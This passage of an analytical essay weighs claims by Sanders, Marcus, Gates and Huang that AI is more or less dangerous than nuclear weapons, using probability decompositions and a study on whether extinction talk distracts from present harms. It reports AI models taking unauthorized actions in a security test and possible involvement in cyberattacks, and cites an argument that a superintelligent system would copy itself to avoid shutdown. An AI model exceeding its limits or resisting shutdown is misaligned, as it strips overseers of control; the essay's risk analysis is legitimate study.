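None of the four gave both a period and a probability for each side of a comparison. Huang came closest by giving a date and a probability, but did not compare AI with anything else.

### Sanders and Marcus

Senator Sanders called AI's potential danger "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons shortly before speaking at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to CBS News. Another of his statements helps identify the technology he was comparing with nuclear weapons. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked for a treaty to ban superintelligence, defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond our control. The treaty would be modeled on the arms control that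 Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated.

If that is the unit, the comparison is between weapons that exist and a machine that may never exist. The chance of a disaster then has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(someone builds it) × P(disaster if someone builds it)

"Superintelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons" can be true even if "AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons" is false, because people may never build superintelligence. Someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 20% chance of existing by 2050, and a 10% chance of killing most people if it does, puts the chance of this disaster at 2%. Much of the danger in the first claim comes from defining superintelligence as a machine beyond our control, which is alarming however it behaves.

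The day after the interview, Marcus answered in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that, by standard estimates, a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people. Those estimates have a serious basis in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, later weapons tests and the number of warheads. Marcus called the AI scenarios "mere speculation".

All of this evidence concerns how many people a nuclear war would kill. Comparing the overall danger also requires the probability of nuclear war, for which there is much less evidence. We can't learn from weapons tests whether a president will launch. Finlay and Cianciolo also left out this probability when they answered Musk nine years earlier.

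Marcus did make a more direct comparison, arguing that even a Covid-scale disaster caused by the misuse of AI would kill only about a tenth as many people as a nuclear war. Covid-19 killed between 19 million and 36 million people, including those whose deaths doctors did not attribute to it at the time. If a large nuclear war killed 360 million people directly, the AI disaster would have to be 10 to 19 times as likely as the war to have the same expected death toll. With the highest famine estimate, 5.3 billion deaths, it would have to be about 150 to 280 times as likely. Marcus therefore has a strong case if Covid is the right scale for an AI disaster.

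It is not clear why Covid should be the limit, though. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people in a world of fewer than 2 billion, and the same share of today's population would be at least 200 million. Marcus would need a reason to think a deliberate attack would do less damage than a natural outbreak already has.

Marcus also expected that after a disaster of that size, at least 85% of the world's population would support shutting down data centers, or even bombing them. This is a reason to think people could stop an AI disaster before it got much worse. The argument works well for a series of cyberattacks, but closing a data center would not stop an epidemic that had already begun. The argument also works less well for a superintelligent system that has copied itself elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and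 Dung, 2026) argues that such a system would have a strong reason to copy itself, since it could achieve almost none of its possible goals if someone switched it off.

Sanders and Marcus disagree much less about what to do than their dispute over ranking AI against nuclear weapons suggests. Marcus wants federal regulation of AI and prefers a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to the one from Sanders. In a later Senate speech, Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That argument requires only that the danger of AI be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a ban, not that it exceed the danger of nuclear weapons.

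### Gates's billion deaths

Gates wrote in 2023 that the risks of AI were real but manageable. In September 2026, he told *Meet the Press* that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths. Two days later, he told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions. Osmonbekov (2026) reported both interviews in *'A billion deaths'*, along with Gates's remark that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing".

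If Gates was comparing worst cases, the claim is false on the highest estimates for nuclear war. A billion deaths is less than a fifth of the 5.3 billion that famine could cause after a war between the United States and Russia, and less than half of the 2.5 billion after the largest war between India and Pakistan. But a billion is well above the 360 million people whom the bombs themselves would kill in the US-Russia war, so someone who doubts the famine estimates could still accept the claim. Gates was not relying on extinction to make AI's worst case the larger one. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a fuller version of his *Meet the Press* remark, in which he said it was "pretty hard to get to 100%".

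The claim does better as an argument from access. Gates said that making a pathogen worse than smallpox used to take a country's resources and that a small group could now do it with AI. If so, a billion deaths from AI misuse might be more likely than a nuclear war, even though a nuclear war could kill more people. How much more likely it has to be depends on the measure:

| Measure | How likely an AI attack that kills 1 billion must be to match nuclear war |
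|---|---|
| Expected loss, counting 360 million direct deaths | about a third as likely |
| Expected loss, counting 5.3 billion famine deaths | 5.3 times as likely |
| Chance of more than 100 million deaths | equally likely |

Even on the most favorable of these measures, "look like nothing" is hard to defend. Suppose it means that the attack is at least 100 times as likely as a nuclear war that kills more than 100 million people. If the chance of such a war in the next ten years is above 1%, the attack can't be 100 times as likely, because its probability would have to be above 100%.

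Gates was talking about people with ill intent using AI, so the matching nuclear case is a warhead in the hands of someone who wants to use it, which is much more dangerous than a warhead in a guarded silo. Very few people with ill intent can get a warhead, which is the best reason to think Gates might be right. But the remark that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist "exists today" is only about ability, and judging the danger also requires estimating how many people would use that ability and how often they would succeed.

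Gates and Sanders both said that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but they emphasize different dangers. Gates considers misuse by terrorists a more imminent risk than AI systems that escape human control, while Sanders wants a treaty about systems that operate beyond human control. The two claims need different tests, because evidence that AI helps terrorists would do little to confirm Sanders's fear, and the same is true of Gates's fear and evidence that AI systems resist shutdown.

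### Huang's 0%

Huang's claim appears to flatly deny the other two. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang said in a CBS interview that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Huang was responding to predictions of a catastrophe by that year, which he called irresponsible, though he accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate.

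Many people who worry about AI could agree with the figure after rounding, because the date is so close. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, both of which round to 0%. The same groups gave much higher figures for 2100, a date Huang did not discuss.

Taken literally, 0% is a much stronger claim than 0.0001%. People who reason consistently update their beliefs by this rule:

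new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

No evidence can change odds of zero. Seeing AI systems break out of their restrictions can worry an observer who started at odds of one in a million, but not one who started at exactly zero.

Huang also suspected that the people who warn about AI have ulterior motives. Nvidia's sales depend on the rapid growth of AI, so he has a motive too. Hinton, by contrast, left a job at Google to speak freely about the dangers. Motives are a good reason to check a speaker's evidence, but we can't use them to judge how likely a disaster is.

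### Which disagreements remain

A person could consistently accept much of what Sanders, Gates and Huang said about the danger of AI, because their claims concern different periods and amounts of harm. AI might be more likely than nuclear weapons to kill over 100 million people by 2057, terrorists might be able to use AI to kill a billion, and the world might still be certain to survive 2030.

Comments from AI experts show the same mixture of disputes. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One expert complained that people think the warnings are only about language models, which is a confusion over what counts as the technology. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical companies, not an evil machine, so the two sides may have different kinds of harm in mind. But an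 expert who wrote that the current approach will not lead to general AI was making a prediction, which no definition can settle.

Most of what remains between Sanders and Marcus is a dispute about probability. For a disaster in which an AI system acts on its own, it helps to divide the probability into steps:

P = P(a powerful system pursues harmful goals) × P(it escapes control if so) × P(it kills on a huge scale if it escapes)

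Suppose two people agree on 50% for the first step and 20% for the next. One thinks an escaped system would have a 10% chance of killing over 100 million people, and the other thinks 0.1%. Their overall estimates are 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the step nobody has observed.

"Speculation" describes some of these steps better than others. Osmonbekov reported that Anthropic had halted some training after one of its models took unauthorized actions during a British government security test, and that OpenAI had paused training to investigate similar behavior. Marcus mentioned cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have been involved. These incidents are real evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits set for them, but very weak evidence about whether a system could kill millions of people. Marcus doubts that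 a system that tried would get very far.

Rendall and colleagues answer the charge of speculation. The political scientist James Fearon had asked how anyone could constructively define a superintelligence that we cannot currently conceive of. They reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable, since viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This is correct, but it only removes a bad reason for confidence that the danger is small, since many things that people can't conceive of never happen. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of AI that seeks power by 2043, but a catastrophe would require more than AI that seeks power.

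The probability of nuclear war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. Any constant yearly chance of failure makes failure almost certain eventually, but how soon depends on the size of that chance. At 1% a year, failure becomes more likely than not after 69 years, and at 0.1% a year, after 693 years. The long-run near-certainty therefore does little to help compare dangers over the next decade.

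They also argue that an international race to build advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely, because governments might automate launch decisions or fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Sanders and Marcus would have to agree on whether to count such a war as a danger of AI or of nuclear weapons. Otherwise, part of their dispute would be about how to classify it.

### The case for putting present harms first

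Some critics object to spending so much time on possible catastrophes when AI is already hurting people. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard notes that the executives' warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. The executives may also profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

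Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, adds that exaggerating AI's power helps companies escape responsibility. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru thinks executives market unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. Huang, who disagrees with Gebru about a great deal, similarly accuses the companies that issue warnings of wanting relief from the laws that already apply to them.

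Exaggeration can also cause harm more directly. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that AI is already causing havoc in areas such as health care, education and war. According to the magazine's summary, overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in medicine and war before it was ready, and made them more likely to accept wrong answers. On this account, a general who believes AI may soon outthink humanity is more likely to trust it to pick targets.

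Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, extend the criticism to optimists. They quote a book by Bender and Hanna that calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. The criticism fits some executives well but fits Sanders badly, since a treaty to ban superintelligence would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable.

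Together, these critics make a strong case for giving priority to present harms. Investigators can identify the victims, courts can hold companies responsible, and governments can see whether a remedy works. Preventing a smaller harm with a known remedy can save more lives per dollar than working on a larger danger that has no known remedy. Money spent on present harms can also prevent future ones if, for example, testing rules make all AI systems more reliable.

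The case is weaker as an answer to which danger is larger. Realized harm is a poor measure for a technology whose abilities are changing quickly, as Joy and Hinton both feared. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" and discuss "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about how the public judges risks, disagrees with the editorial. The phrase "actual risks" blurs the distinction between harms that have already happened and risks, which concern what may happen. A danger can be a real risk today even if the harm would come in ten years.

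Experts who study AI's risks don't divide neatly into two camps either. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power, picked by 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk, so even the most common worry had only about twice the support expected by chance. Overreliance on AI, one of the most familiar present harms, ranked 8th as a worry but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may weigh concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture, or that dangers outside their own specialty may stand out more to them.

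### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the critics' argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated different harms, such as extinction, biased decisions, misinformation and job losses.

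In the third and largest experiment, 4,800 Americans judged whether AI could cause each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If talk of extinction makes people worry less about other harms, those who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

Headlines about AI's existential risk generally did not reduce people's concern about its immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. With or without the headlines, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

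The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the experiments, so three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by luck even if none were true. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the standard, with a p-value of 0.051. Ratings didn't drop in the larger third experiment. The evidence therefore counts against a large, immediate effect on people's concerns, but doesn't exclude a small one.

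Participants rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of immediate ones, even though they were asked to suppose that the harm had occurred. The scale ran only from 1 to 10, so someone who gave biased hiring an 8 could give extinction at most a 10, however much worse they thought it was. The ratings are useful for measuring changes in concern, but not for estimating how much harm each danger would do.

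The experiments also tested individuals, while Lennard and Gebru were mostly complaining about companies and governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, makes this point and adds that the findings leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but if a regulator has 20 investigators, any who spend the week on bioweapons are not investigating biased hiring.

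However, it isn't obvious that talk of extinction has shifted such budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that this talk distracts from present harms. Investment in AI rose while people were talking about extinction, but the paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the rush of investment then made people worry. Even if the talk had caused the investment, it would not follow that this led anyone to neglect present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract governments. A critic who wanted to show that they have would need to compare what regulators did before and after the warnings, or in countries with more and less of this talk.

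American politics in late 2026 gives a rough indication of whether fear of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Giella cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. Giella also reports that voters in the November elections passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centers. Fear of extinction evidently had not made people ignore local data centers. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they would have done more about other present harms if they had heard less about extinction.

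### Two of the claims in full

Gates's claim is easiest to defend as a comparison of probabilities:

> Between 2027 and 2036, small groups using AI to carry out a biological attack are more likely to kill over 100 million people than the nine nuclear-armed states are to do so in a nuclear war, judging by tests of how much AI helps such groups, the record of past attacks, and the history of nuclear crises.

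This leaves out "look like nothing", because that phrase implies a far larger gap than the argument from access can support. It also leaves out the billion deaths, because the threshold of 100 million makes the exact toll unimportant. Good evidence that AI gives little help to people without laboratory training would count strongly against the claim, as would a large improvement in how fast countries can detect an outbreak and distribute a vaccine. A sharp rise in the danger of nuclear war could make the claim false even if AI stayed just as dangerous.

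Sanders's claim needs a different form if the unit is superintelligence:

> If someone builds an AI system that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control, it will be more likely to kill over 1 billion people in its first ten years than the world's nuclear weapons are in the same period. This judgment is based on how today's most capable AI systems behave, what is known about controlling them, and the history of nuclear crises.

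This claim would be weaker if there were a reliable way to check such a system's goals before anyone used it, or evidence that people could regain control after losing it. It would gain support if present systems began to resist shutdown more often as they became more capable.

The "if" at the beginning matters a great deal. Suppose the system, if built, would have a 10% chance of killing over a billion people in its first ten years, and nuclear weapons have a 1% chance of doing so in the same time. The claim is then true. But if the chance that anyone builds the system in time is below 10%, nuclear weapons are still the greater danger overall. Marcus could therefore accept the claim as written and still reject what Sanders told CBS. They would then be disagreeing about whether anyone will build such a machine.
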